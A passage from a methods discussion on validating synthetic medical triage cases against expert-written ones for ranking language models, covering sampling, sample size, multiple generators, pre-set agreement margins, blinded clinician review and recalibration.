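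The clinicians must not select cases to check because they look suspicious, since errors would be more common among those cases than in the rest of the set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer versions can account for cases chosen during the evaluation. PPI also treats the human answers as correct, so any clinician mistakes remain in the estimate.

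### A study that would test substitution

A proper test of whether synthetic triage cases can replace expert-written ones would need the following.

Researchers should compare the two sets using many models of similar ability, because one very weak model can produce a high correlation almost by itself, as Mistral-7B did. Thirty good models from different developers would be reasonable. If their scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, the 95% interval would run from 0.62 to 0.90. Researchers should fit any calibration line to some of the models and test it on the others, or the line will look more accurate than it is.

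**A larger expert-written set** would make calibration more reliable. With only 54 cases in TRIAGE, nobody can tell whether the synthetic set has reversed two models or TRIAGE had them in the wrong order. If two models differ by five percentage points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the cases, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 620 cases. New, unpublished cases would also prevent models from gaining points by remembering the answers.

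A study with one generator can't show whether its results apply to synthetic cases in general or only to cases from that generator. Researchers should use several generators, report results for each one and for the pooled set, and compare models on cases that neither model wrote. Rahmani and colleagues found that rankings of search systems agreed better with human-based rankings when the test combined material from GPT-4 and T5, but they tried this on only one collection.

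Researchers should fix agreement margins in advance, because otherwise they can describe almost any result as close agreement. For choosing between models, they might require the synthetic set to correctly order 95% of model pairs that are at least five points apart on the expert-written set. For predicting absolute scores, they might require an average error of less than three points on models not used for calibration. The whole confidence interval should meet the margin, as in an equivalence test of realism. A set meant only for screening could have looser margins.

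Doctors should triage a random mix of synthetic and expert-written cases without seeing the answer key or knowing who wrote each case. This would reveal wrong or undecidable answers in both sets, which researchers could otherwise mistake for differences in difficulty. Authorship should be hidden because people may judge a case more harshly if they think a model wrote it. At least two doctors should triage each case independently, so that one doctor's mistake doesn't become the correct answer.

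Calibration should be repeated when new models appear, because a line fitted to older models may not hold for newer ones, especially once the synthetic scores approach 100%. Older models can also become unavailable. McCalla and colleagues could not include the two Claude versions in a later check because Anthropic had retired them. Researchers should keep some synthetic and some expert-written cases private, test each new generation of models on both, and stop using the synthetic set as a substitute if agreement between the two sets of scores no longer meets the margins.
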